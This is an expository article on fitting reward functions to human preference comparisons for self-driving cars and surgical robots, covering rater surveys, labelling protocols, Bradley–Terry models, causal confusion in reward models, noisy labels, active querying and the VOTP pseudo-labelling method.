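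On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. In each test, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own. The style they believed was theirs correlated strongly with the one they preferred (0.86) but less with their actual style (0.40). An owner who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore want it to drive more carefully than they did in the recordings.

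The experiment was small, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four tests. The main analysis also treated each student's answers in different tests as separate data points, which makes the evidence from 15 people look stronger than it is. But later work mostly agrees. Most of the 352 people in a Florida Atlantic University survey wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues tested 42 people on rural roads in a moving simulator for *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024). The 32 who finished preferred a passive style, and the results did not confirm that people like a copy of their own driving. The other ten left with motion sickness, and they probably had the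 most reason to want a gentle ride.

In the newest test, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*) had 14 people drive a simulated motorway, then adjust an automated car's driving style on a screen until they were comfortable. The adjusted car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the centre of the lane, and left longer gaps. The longer gaps are good evidence of preference, because participants could set the following distance. The lane position is weaker evidence, because the screen had no setting for it and software may simply steer more steadily than people do.

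Passengers want more than caution. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, 24 people rated two recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, as more comfortable and natural than a machine-learning controller. Recordings of an owner's driving can therefore still teach a car what human driving feels like, but engineers should ask owners which style they prefer while they are riding as passengers.

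Researchers can also watch what passengers do. Economists call answers to questions *stated preferences* and choices in real situations *revealed preferences*, and the two often differ. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) put 12 people in an autonomous car and gave them other things to do. They found no effect of passengers' attitudes to autonomous driving on how they intervened or where they looked. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result is a reason not to rely on questionnaires to predict takeovers.

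### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about crashes in which a car must sacrifice either its passengers or other people. In the first survey, 76% of 182 respondents said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and average approval in the second survey was 23% when it would save only one.

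Respondents to surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues were less willing to buy a self-driving car that minimised deaths than one that protected its passengers. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with a companion, in some cases a family member, and their median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for the first kind of car and 50 for the second. In the sixth survey, the median was 59 without government rules requiring cars to minimise deaths, and 21 with them. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such rules could increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

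These are all stated preferences, since no respondent actually bought a car. The surveys also described crashes whose outcomes were certain, which real drivers rarely face. They found a conflict between what people prefer as citizens and what the same people prefer as customers. A company that asks raters "Which car would you buy?" may therefore fit a different reward from one that asks "Which car should be on the road?", even if both ask the same people.

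*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that whether people imagined themselves as passengers, pedestrians or observers strongly determined which action they preferred. Specialists may differ from all of these groups. Only a few of the autonomous-vehicle experts interviewed in *All things equal* expressed the wish for self-protection that is common among the public. Regulators can also overrule customers, at least in principle. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that Germany's Ethics Commission decided driverless cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants.

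Ordinary driving may produce less conflict than these dilemmas suggest. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans everyday traffic situations and asked how the car should move. Participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit other road users. Such questions are also more useful for training, because a car constantly decides how much room to give a cyclist and almost never has to choose whom to kill. Researchers at North Carolina State University have developed a method for collecting moral judgments of everyday driving as training data and tested it on philosophers (NC State, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, 2025).

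Engineers should ask people about what they can perceive or will have to live with. Passengers can judge how hard a car brakes, and pedestrians can judge whether it came too close. Surgeons can judge a stitch. Patients can't, but they can say before the operation whether they would accept a longer procedure for a smaller scar, and they can report pain and complications afterwards. Trained raters can label thousands of clips, as Waymo's raters did for its dataset of rare scenes, but they bear none of the consequences. Regulators are best placed to decide which risks are unacceptable regardless of anyone's preferences.

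### Why one vote hides several criteria

Even within one profession, people want different things. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of surgical assistant robots and found that 20 raised the problem of matching the robot to surgeons' preferences, which vary with training, experience and approach to the procedure. Most of the robots guided the camera during keyhole surgery.

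A survey about such camera views shows how much the results depend on the question asked. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AffordView, software that predicts where a surgeon will work next, then crops and enlarges the video to centre that spot without moving the camera. Twenty-eight surgeons from 21 hospitals each compared AffordView with the original video in ten pairs of clips, and with a version that followed the instruments in ten more. For each pair, they judged accuracy, stability and zoom separately.

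| Criterion | Preferred AffordView to the original video | Preferred AffordView to instrument tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the view | 77.1% | 75.4% |
| Stability | 48.6% | 75.7% |
| Zoom | 53.6% | 61.8% |

Surgeons clearly preferred AffordView to the original video on accuracy but had no clear preference on stability or zoom. The three figures average about 60%, which looks like mild approval of everything. If the surgeons had given only one overall vote per pair, an algorithm could not have identified which quality they liked, and might have learned to reward the zoom because it appeared in the same clips as the accurate framing. The separate answers showed Gu and colleagues that the zoom needed work, so before trying the software in operations they added a module that times zooming from the instruments' movement.

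The 77.1% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary footage, because the researchers chose clips in which the two versions centred on the most distant points. The 280 answers behind it also came from only 28 people. If *n* answers come in groups of *k* per person, and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 280 answers are worth 100, and the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to 8. The preference for accuracy easily survives this.

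Surgeons' behavior in the operating room was consistent with this. In 12 matched pairs of gallbladder operations, surgeons with AffordView gave the camera assistant about three fewer spoken instructions during one stage of dissection and two fewer during another. However, the assistants were novices, and experienced ones might have needed fewer instructions anyway.

Safety was not one of the three criteria. Cropping hides the edge of the picture, and Gu and colleagues warn that a surgeon may miss events there, such as an electrically powered instrument touching healthy tissue.

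### Can untrained people judge surgery?

Surgeons' time is expensive, so it would help if other people could label the clips. Karimi and colleagues cite research in which untrained people assessed surgical skill from recordings quickly and accurately across several specialties. Their scores also correlated highly with experts' scores on basic robotic exercises without tissue.

A high correlation with expert scores doesn't prove that lay scores are accurate, because lay raters can rank surgeons correctly while scoring all of them too generously. It is also easier to tell a beginner from an expert than to choose between two competent stitches, which is the judgment needed to train a robot that already sews fairly well.

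Gu and colleagues' work also suggests that context matters a great deal. They asked medical students to mark where the surgeon was going to work on 141 images from gallbladder operations, and compared the marks with those of surgeons who had more than ten years' experience. After the students watched the clip surrounding each image, their error was about 35 pixels smaller than with the still image alone, in a picture 854 pixels wide, and they agreed with each other almost as well as the senior surgeons did. But the clips also showed what the surgeon did next, so the students may have been recognising an expert's choice in hindsight, which does not show that they could tell a good choice from a bad one.

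Lay raters are therefore a reasonable choice for judging visible things such as smoothness, wasted movement or a dropped needle. For anything that depends on anatomy, engineers should first have surgeons and lay raters label the same sample of clips, then use lay raters only for the criteria on which the two groups agree.

### A labelling protocol

Labelling should start with a separate question for each criterion, which for a stitch might be distance from the edge, spacing and how gently the robot handled the tissue. Raters should also say whether they would have stopped the robot. They need the options "about equal" and "I can't tell", because a forced guess looks the same as a preference in the data. An overall vote can come last, and comparing it with the other answers shows how much weight raters give to each criterion.

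Training should help raters agree on what happened in a clip but leave their preferences alone. In one of Bıyık's driving experiments, one user preferred hitting another car to leaving the road. Another mistook some collisions for near misses, which they thought could be acceptable to keep up speed. Practice clips with known answers would show the second user that the cars had touched. The first user may have misunderstood the task or may really have held that view, so someone should ask which, though neither answer should determine whether a car is allowed to crash.

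Some pairs should appear twice, well apart and with the clips in swapped positions. If a rater picks the clip they really prefer with probability *c* each time, they will give the same answer twice with probability

*c*² + (1 − *c*)².

At *c* = 0.9 this is 82%. Two equally careful raters who want the same thing would also agree on about 82% of pairs. If they agree on only 60%, carelessness can't explain the gap, and they probably want different things.

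Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. Suppose two raters each call 90% of clips safe and agree on 80% of all clips. They would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts chance agreement *p*ₑ from observed agreement *p*ₒ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

In this case, the two raters never labeled the same clip unsafe. For numerical ratings and positions, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, as Gu and colleagues did. Their version measures the reliability of the average of several raters, which is higher than that of a single rater. With three raters, an individual reliability of 0.5 gives an average with a reliability of 0.75, so engineers who plan to use one rater per clip need the individual figure.

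Engineers should keep each rater's labels separate after collection. A clip scored 9 and 1 has the same average as a clip scored 5 twice, but the first may have frightened someone. If raters disagree because a question was unclear, engineers should rewrite it and ask again. If some raters lacked information, such as a scan, they should see it or skip the question. If raters have different tastes, engineers can offer a setting or fit several reward functions. Bıyık, for example, models a mixed group's answers as coming from several reward functions, because a single one cannot represent people with different goals.

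When groups with opposing interests disagree, someone with public responsibility has to settle the trade-off. If passengers like a quick turn that pedestrians find threatening, that person must decide how much room pedestrians get. Collecting more passenger labels would only make the learned reward a more precise estimate of what passengers prefer. If even one qualified rater says they would have stopped the machine, an expert should review the clip before it enters the training data, however many others preferred it.

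## Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Once raters have compared enough clips, a training algorithm turns their answers into a function that can score trajectories nobody has judged. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model. These methods assume that each moment of a trajectory earns some reward, that people judge a clip by its total reward, and that they pick the clip with the higher total more reliably when the totals are further apart.

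### From answers to scores

Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and let *R*(A) be the sum of these rewards over every step of clip A. If *P* is the probability that a person prefers A to B, the model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference between the totals:

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *R*(A) − *R*(B).

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = exp *R*(A) / (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*R*(A) − *R*(B)])).

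If the clips' total rewards are 2 and 1, a person prefers the first clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on their difference.

To fit *r*, the algorithm makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. Let *y* be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they called the clips equal. The algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss,

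*L* = −Σ [*y* log *P* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*)],

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss positive, and reducing the loss raises the probability of what people actually said. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.73 adds 0.31 to the loss, and the opposite answer would add 1.31. The sign is easy to drop. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, print the loss without it. Anyone who minimised that formula as printed would fit a reward that favours the clips people rejected, although the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

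### One training step

Suppose a car's reward at a junction depends on two features, its clearance from other vehicles and the delay it causes. A clip's total reward is *w*₁ × clearance + *w*₂ × delay, and both weights start at zero. Someone compares two clips and prefers the one with 1 unit more clearance and 0.5 units less delay, so the feature difference is Δ = (1, −0.5). With zero weights, both totals are zero, so the predicted probability of this preference is *P* = 0.50.

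For a preferred clip, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − *P*)Δ. The algorithm moves the weights the opposite way, so with a step size of 1 the new weights are

(0, 0) + (1 − 0.50) × (1, −0.5) = (0.5, −0.25).

The difference between the totals is now 0.5 × 1 + (−0.25) × (−0.5) = 0.625, and the probability of the person's answer has risen to 0.65. A second step on the same answer would raise it to 0.74. The steps shrink as *P* approaches 1, since the algorithm learns little from an answer it already predicts.

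The weights now make clearance look twice as important as delay, but only because the two clips happened to differ in that ratio. If the next person prefers a clip with 1 unit more clearance and 1 unit more delay, the same rule moves the weights to about (0.94, 0.19). The reward now increases with delay, which nobody wanted. Further comparisons would usually correct this if some of them show clips with similar clearance and different delays.

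### The electrocautery study

Most recent reward models are neural networks, which have thousands of weights or more but learn from the same loss. In 2024, Karimi and colleagues trained one for electrocautery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electrically powered tool.

Their robot observed the scene as a point cloud, a set of points in space measured by a depth camera from one side. They first trained an encoder to compress 256 points into 256 numbers, and a second network to rebuild the cloud from those numbers. The reward model received these numbers and the position of the tool's tip.

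The first experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, the robot had to touch two spheres in either order. In the other, it had to reach the single point where a flap of tissue was attached to the surface below, inferring that point from the flap's shape. For each scene, a program generated 30 deliberately poor trajectories that wandered between random points and the targets. There were 30 scenes for the spheres and 60 for the tissue.

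No person ranked these trajectories. A formula did, by scoring each moment according to how close the tool was to the nearest remaining target:

score = 1 / (squared distance + a small constant).

Karimi and colleagues trained the reward model on 14,000 of the resulting pairwise rankings for each task, without giving it the formula. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward, with 450 simulated robots running in parallel. This policy succeeded in about 80% of attempts at each task. A policy trained directly on the formula succeeded in 85% of attempts with the spheres and almost 90% with the tissue, so the rankings conveyed most of the information in the formula.

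The learned-reward policies also outperformed imitation policies by 64.13% with the spheres and 44.70% with the tissue, even when the imitation policies copied the same number of trajectories, all from an expert. Part of the advantage probably came from practice in recovering from mistakes, which the recordings could not provide.

For the physical trials, Karimi and colleagues mounted an electrocautery tool on a robot arm and attached one piece of bovine muscle to another. They reused the encoder, reward and policy from simulation and collected no new rankings. In each trial, the policy generated 200 possible paths, the learned reward scored them, and the robot followed the highest-scoring one. A hand-written routine then moved the tool from side to side to make the cut. Five of seven trials succeeded. In the other two, the tool stopped just short of the attachment point after the encoder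 reconstructed the real tissue poorly.

With seven trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The study shows that a reward learned from rankings can guide a real tool to a target in dead tissue. It doesn't show what surgeons prefer, and Karimi and colleagues left a test with human rankings to later work. The study also didn't measure safety, since the formula rewards closeness to the target but has no penalty for burning healthy tissue on the way.

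### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons may fit several rewards equally well. Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second it spends at a junction, and an engineer adds 2 points to every second. The totals for any two five-second clips both rise by 10, so the predicted preference between them does not change. But the car now earns 1 point for each second at the junction, so it would earn the most by never leaving. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that learning from summed rewards performed catastrophically in tasks of variable length without a correction for this ambiguity.

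One remedy is to let raters compare attempts of different lengths, so that the added constant no longer cancels. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that endless comparisons between clips of any length would determine the reward for every step that can occur. The proof assumes that people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

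Raters' mistakes help show how much better one option is than another. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble with equal chances of winning something and losing 10 points. A rater who never errs ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10 points, which the ranking doesn't show. If raters sometimes err, their error rate indicates the size of the difference, since a clip preferred 73% of the time is 1 point better than the alternative and one preferred 88% of the time is 2 points better.

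Comparisons between clips reveal little about how large the penalty for serious harm should be, because almost everyone prefers a safe crossing to a crash. One hand-written junction reward described earlier subtracted 10 points for a collision when it should have subtracted about 180,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 10-point gap already predicts that 99.995% of answers will favour the safe clip, so engineers could not afford enough comparisons to distinguish the two penalties. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles do reveal the size of the gap, so engineers could ask whether someone would accept a one-in-a-million risk of a collision to save ten seconds. But people find such small probabilities hard to judge, and crash statistics and public rules are a better basis for the penalty.

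Comparisons also don't determine the reward for events that appear in none of the clips. If no rater saw the robot nick an artery, the labels don't constrain how the model scores that event. Skalse and colleagues note that in situations very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalizes. This is a concern whenever engineers learn a reward on simulated tissue and then use it for a patient.

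### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

A reward model can also predict people's answers well by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour, a problem called causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known formula to label the comparisons so that they could measure the effects of the confusion. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on pairs of trajectories it had not seen.

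| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Task success with the learned reward | Task success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every training trajectory. The reward model therefore learned to score how far back the spoon had moved rather than its distance from the mouth, since the two were nearly equivalent in the training data. Reinforcement learning then produced a policy that moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, because the score kept rising. This policy earned 277 points from the learned reward, while a policy that fed the person properly earned 124.

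In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with success, and the trained arm folded up and spun. The reward model had correctly marked folded arms as bad in the test pairs, but those arms weren't spinning. Optimisation moves a policy towards whatever scores highest, which is often behaviour that neither the training nor the test pairs included.

Tien and colleagues also removed the food from the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model, although the labels still depended on it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in only 4% of attempts. The same could happen in surgery when surgeons judge a clip using a scan or a sense of touch that the robot lacks. Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task, and adding a direct input for whether a scratch had occurred helped greatly in the scratching task. Larger networks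 did not reliably help, and a penalty for departing from the training data worsened performance.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Researchers also dispute whether people compare total rewards. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but swerves away with a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so its total reward is higher, but most people would surely prefer the second.

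Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how much worse someone did than they could have done. If each action has a certain result,

regret = best total available at the start − (rewards in the clip + best total still available at the end).

Suppose a scrape loses 5 points and a crash loses 100. The first car could have avoided any loss, but by the end of the clip it is bound to crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could do no better than a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The first clip has a 99% chance of being preferred under summed reward, but the second is almost certain to be preferred under regret.

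The two models also treat luck differently. A driver who pulls out without looking and happens to meet no traffic has made a bad decision with a good outcome. When results depend on chance, the regret model scores the decision, which is what a safety engineer would want raters to do. But the model assumes that raters can recognise a bad decision when it ends well.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the costs and payments in a simple delivery game, then asked them to compare short clips of the van. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person gave. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted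 them well. With enough answers, both led to nearly optimal policies. Regret needed fewer answers, but it is harder to compute because the algorithm must estimate the best possible result from every situation.

Other proposals fall between the two. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people add the rewards in a clip to their guess of the reward that will follow. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that raters can foresee how the policy they are watching will continue, without knowing what the best policy would do. If people judge by regret but engineers fit a reward function as if they judged by summed rewards, the fitted function measures how good each decision was compared with the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

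The evidence modestly favours the regret model, but most of it comes from a game on a grid, and raters watching surgery or traffic may judge differently. Engineers can partly avoid choosing between the two models by showing raters complete attempts that begin in the same situation. The models then make identical predictions if chance plays no part. Engineers can also change how people judge, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes. Because instructions can affect raters' judgments, engineers should record the instructions with the labels.

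### When the labels are wrong

The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes in comparing clips of similar quality, and more data can average these out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), mistakes of this kind changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still improved with more comparisons in roughly the predicted way, although the mistakes probably increased the number of comparisons needed.

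Careless errors are different, because they also affect easy pairs. If a rater gives the wrong answer at random with probability *ε*, the chance of seeing A chosen becomes

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*P*.

At *ε* = 0.1, a clip that everyone truly prefers wins only 90% of the time. An algorithm that doesn't account for careless answers will estimate that the clips' rewards differ by about 2.2 points, even if one of them shows a crash. Engineers can include *ε* in the model, but they need a good estimate of it.

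Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) corrupted labels in simulated walking and running tasks, either at random or according to features of the clips. They applied RIME, an algorithm that detects and corrects suspicious labels. With 10% of labels wrong, errors tied to features did more harm than random errors in 83% of cases. With 40% wrong, a simulated runner scored about 309 points under random errors, but only 2 when the errors fell on the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain.

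Some patterns of error did less harm than random errors. An AI model that labelled images of a pole balancing on a cart was wrong 46% of the time, yet the policy still learned to balance the pole fairly well, because most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images. Random errors at the same rate ruined the policy. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three other algorithms. In more than half of the settings for each of three tasks, RIME did not perform best. One of the others, which adds labels inferred by its own reward model, often did worst, probably because it copied its own mistakes.

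*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) handles corrupted feedback differently, using a method that trains a policy without a separate reward model. Engineers state the largest share of labels they think could be wrong. If they say 30%, the method in principle accepts any policy that agrees with at least 70% of the labels, so a few false labels can't rule out the right policy. In a simulated obstacle task, reversing 30% of the labels reduced the share of attempts that took the preferred route from 88% to 84%. With SimPO, a rival method, the share fell from 43% to 21%. RoDiF's performance dropped more in block stacking, where the share of attempts that followed the preferred order fell from 52% to 41%.

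The stated share of wrong labels has to match the real error rate or slightly exceed it. Vatsa and colleagues knew the rate because they had reversed the labels themselves. Engineers with human labels can estimate it from pairs that raters see twice, but this misses errors that raters make consistently.

An apparent labeling error may also be a real preference. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the written reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper treats these contradictions as noise, but carelessness alone should not cause much more than 50% disagreement, so the people may have been judging something that the written reward omits.

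To handle disagreement among raters, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models and learns how to weight them for each trajectory. This improved predictions and policies in simulation.

### Checking a reward model

The usual first check is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that the model predicts correctly. It is better to hold out whole trajectories, as Tien and colleagues did, because pairs that share a trajectory are not independent. Low accuracy is a clear sign of a problem, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the reward will train a good policy. In the electrocautery study by Karimi and colleagues, halving the sphere task's data from 6,525 comparisons to 3,262 lowered accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.9%, but the policy needed the larger set to reach 80% success.

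Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model's confidence is justified. A calibration check groups pairs by predicted probability and compares that probability with how often people made the predicted choice. If the model gives 200 clips a 90% chance of being preferred and people prefer only 150 of them, it is overconfident. A 90% prediction implies a reward gap of 2.2 points, whereas a 75% success rate implies 1.1, so the model has roughly doubled the difference between the clips in these pairs. Errors like this distort trade-offs, for example between slightly more clearance and slightly more delay.

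Neither check covers behaviour that appears only after training, so engineers also need to train a policy on the reward and have people judge the result. If the learned reward scores a bad new trajectory above a good one, as it did in the feeding task, the reward is at fault, and more reinforcement learning will make the behaviour worse. If the reward scores the good trajectory higher but the policy doesn't produce it, reinforcement learning has failed to find it. Engineers can add people's labels on the new trajectories to the next round of reward training, although a later policy may exploit a different flaw in the reward.

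Engineers can find some flaws in a reward model before training a policy by deliberately building bad trajectories and scoring them. At a junction, the car might never move, cross quickly through too small a gap, or be about to collide when the clip ends. For suturing, a surgeon could sew a smooth, quick stitch that barely catches the tissue. If any of these outscores a sound trajectory, engineers should add the pair to the training data with a human label. They then need new bad examples for the next check, because a model trained on the old ones may have learned to recognise only those.

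## Learning from only a few labelled videos

A surgeon who takes 30 seconds to compare two clips of a stitch would need more than 80 hours for 10,000 comparisons. Researchers have three main ways to reduce this work. They can ask people for only the comparisons likely to be most informative, use an algorithm to extend a few human labels to other clips, or have an AI model that handles both images and text compare the clips.

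### Asking the most informative question

Bıyık shows that choosing the pair of clips whose answer the algorithm is least able to predict can lead to useless questions. If the two clips are identical, the algorithm cannot predict the answer at all, so the pair looks ideal by this rule, but the algorithm learns nothing from the answer. Nearly identical clips cause the same problem, and people find them hard to compare.

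A better rule, which *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) introduced, also takes account of how sure the person will be:

information = *H*(answer) − average of *H*(answer | ω).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the reward functions ω that remain possible. Suppose again that a "courteous" and a "brisk" reward are equally likely for the car at the junction. If the clips are nearly identical, a person picks either one with probability 0.5 under both rewards. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the answer provides no information. If the person would pick the first clip with probability 0.9 under the courteous reward and 0.1 under the brisk one, the first term is still 1 bit but the second falls to 0.47, so the answer provides 0.53 bits on average. The algorithm can stop asking once the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify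 the person's time.

Bıyık tested this rule with 15 people and a simulated car on a highway. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by the new rule and 15 chosen by an older rule that ignores the person's uncertainty, in random order. Participants found the new rule's questions easier and preferred the driving that the car learned from those questions. Both differences were statistically significant. The study did not test whether the car drove safely.

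Later work uses active questioning in similar ways. In the numerical tests of *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a controller trained on 20 well-chosen comparisons performed similarly to one trained on 280. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older rule but excludes pairs with identical features, though near-duplicates can remain. The average emotion score of its simulated passengers improved in seven of nine scenarios. The algorithm could change the weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness, but Mo and colleagues fixed the weight on collision risk so that no passenger's answers could lower it.

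Questions can also be unpleasant if a passenger has to experience each driving style before comparing it, because an algorithm that selects styles to get informative answers may try very harsh braking. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) mostly avoided such extremes in simulations by starting from a model of human driving.

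### Extending a few labels to thousands of clips

Laboratories often have many recordings that nobody has compared. An algorithm can give these recordings *pseudo-labels*, which are preference labels inferred from a few human ones. The method in the KAIST press release, VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference), does this. Luu and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They assume that if one new clip looks like a clip people preferred, and another looks like one people rejected, people would probably prefer the first.

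VOTP first uses a video model to turn each clip into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Luu and colleagues use S3D, which was already trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. Clips that show similar movements should get similar embeddings, and the distance between two embeddings measures how different the clips look.

The next step matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones by *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each of the *N* labelled clips holds 1/*N* of the material, and each of the *M* unlabelled clips must receive 1/*M* of it. Moving material from labelled clip *i* to unlabelled clip *k* costs the distance *c*ᵢₖ between their embeddings. The algorithm looks for the transport plan μ that minimises

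Σ *c*ᵢₖ μᵢₖ,

where μᵢₖ is the amount moved from *i* to *k*. A large μᵢₖ means that the two clips are a good match.

A *preference matrix* *R* records what people said about the labelled clips. The entry *R*ᵢⱼ is −1 if someone preferred clip *i* to clip *j*, 1 if they preferred *j*, and 0 if they called the clips equal or never compared them. The score for unlabelled clips 1 and 2 is then

*S* = Σ *R*ᵢⱼ (μᵢ₁μⱼ₂ − μᵢ₂μⱼ₁),

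summed over all *i* and *j*. The first product is large when *i* matches clip 1 and *j* matches clip 2. The second is large when they match the other way round. A negative score favours clip 1, and a positive score favours clip 2.

Take the smallest possible case, in which a person has compared two clips and preferred A to B. The algorithm finds this transport plan for two unlabelled clips:

| | Unlabelled clip 1 | Unlabelled clip 2 |
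|---|---|---|
| Labelled clip A (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Labelled clip B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The entry for A and B in the preference matrix is −1, so it contributes −(0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.15. The entry for B and A is 1, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.15. The score is therefore −0.30.

Scores shrink as the number of labelled clips grows, so VOTP divides each score by the largest possible score, which is the number of non-zero entries in *R* divided by *N*². Here that maximum is 2/4 = 0.5, so the normalised score is −0.30 / 0.5 = −0.6. The algorithm infers that people would prefer clip 1.

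VOTP keeps a pseudo-label only if the size of its normalised score reaches a threshold. It would keep this label at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Luu and colleagues used values from 0.15 to 0.6, depending on the task. If engineers pick the threshold by watching which policy behaves best, they are using extra human judgment that the label count doesn't include.

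The algorithm then fits a reward model to both the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels, using the usual loss for comparisons. It uses this model to score all the recordings, then trains a policy on them.

### What ten labels achieved

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on simulated robots that hop or walk, and on a simulated arm that opens a door, opens a drawer, slides a plate or sweeps a puck into a hole. Each task had 10 labelled pairs. Each locomotion task also had 10,000 unlabelled pairs, and each manipulation task had 50,000. In the table, a locomotion score of about 100 matches an expert policy.

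| What the policy learned from | Locomotion score | Manipulation success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 labels and pseudo-labels from the reward model itself (SURF) | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| 10 labels and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Correct labels for all pairs | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| The benchmark's own reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |
| No reward (every reward set to zero) | 50.4 | 51.4% |

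In locomotion tasks, VOTP did as well as training with correct labels for every pair. SURF, an older method, did worse on these tasks than training with the 10 labels alone, probably because its reward model learned from its own incorrect labels. VOTP avoids this problem because its video model learned from other data.

VOTP's gain in manipulation is smaller than its 37-point lead over the 10-label policy suggests. With all rewards set to zero, the training algorithm mostly imitated the recordings and still succeeded 51.4% of the time, so a reward fitted to 10 labels was worse than no reward. VOTP improved on the zero reward by about 16 percentage points. It beat the best rival method by less than 4 points in manipulation, compared with about 7 in locomotion.

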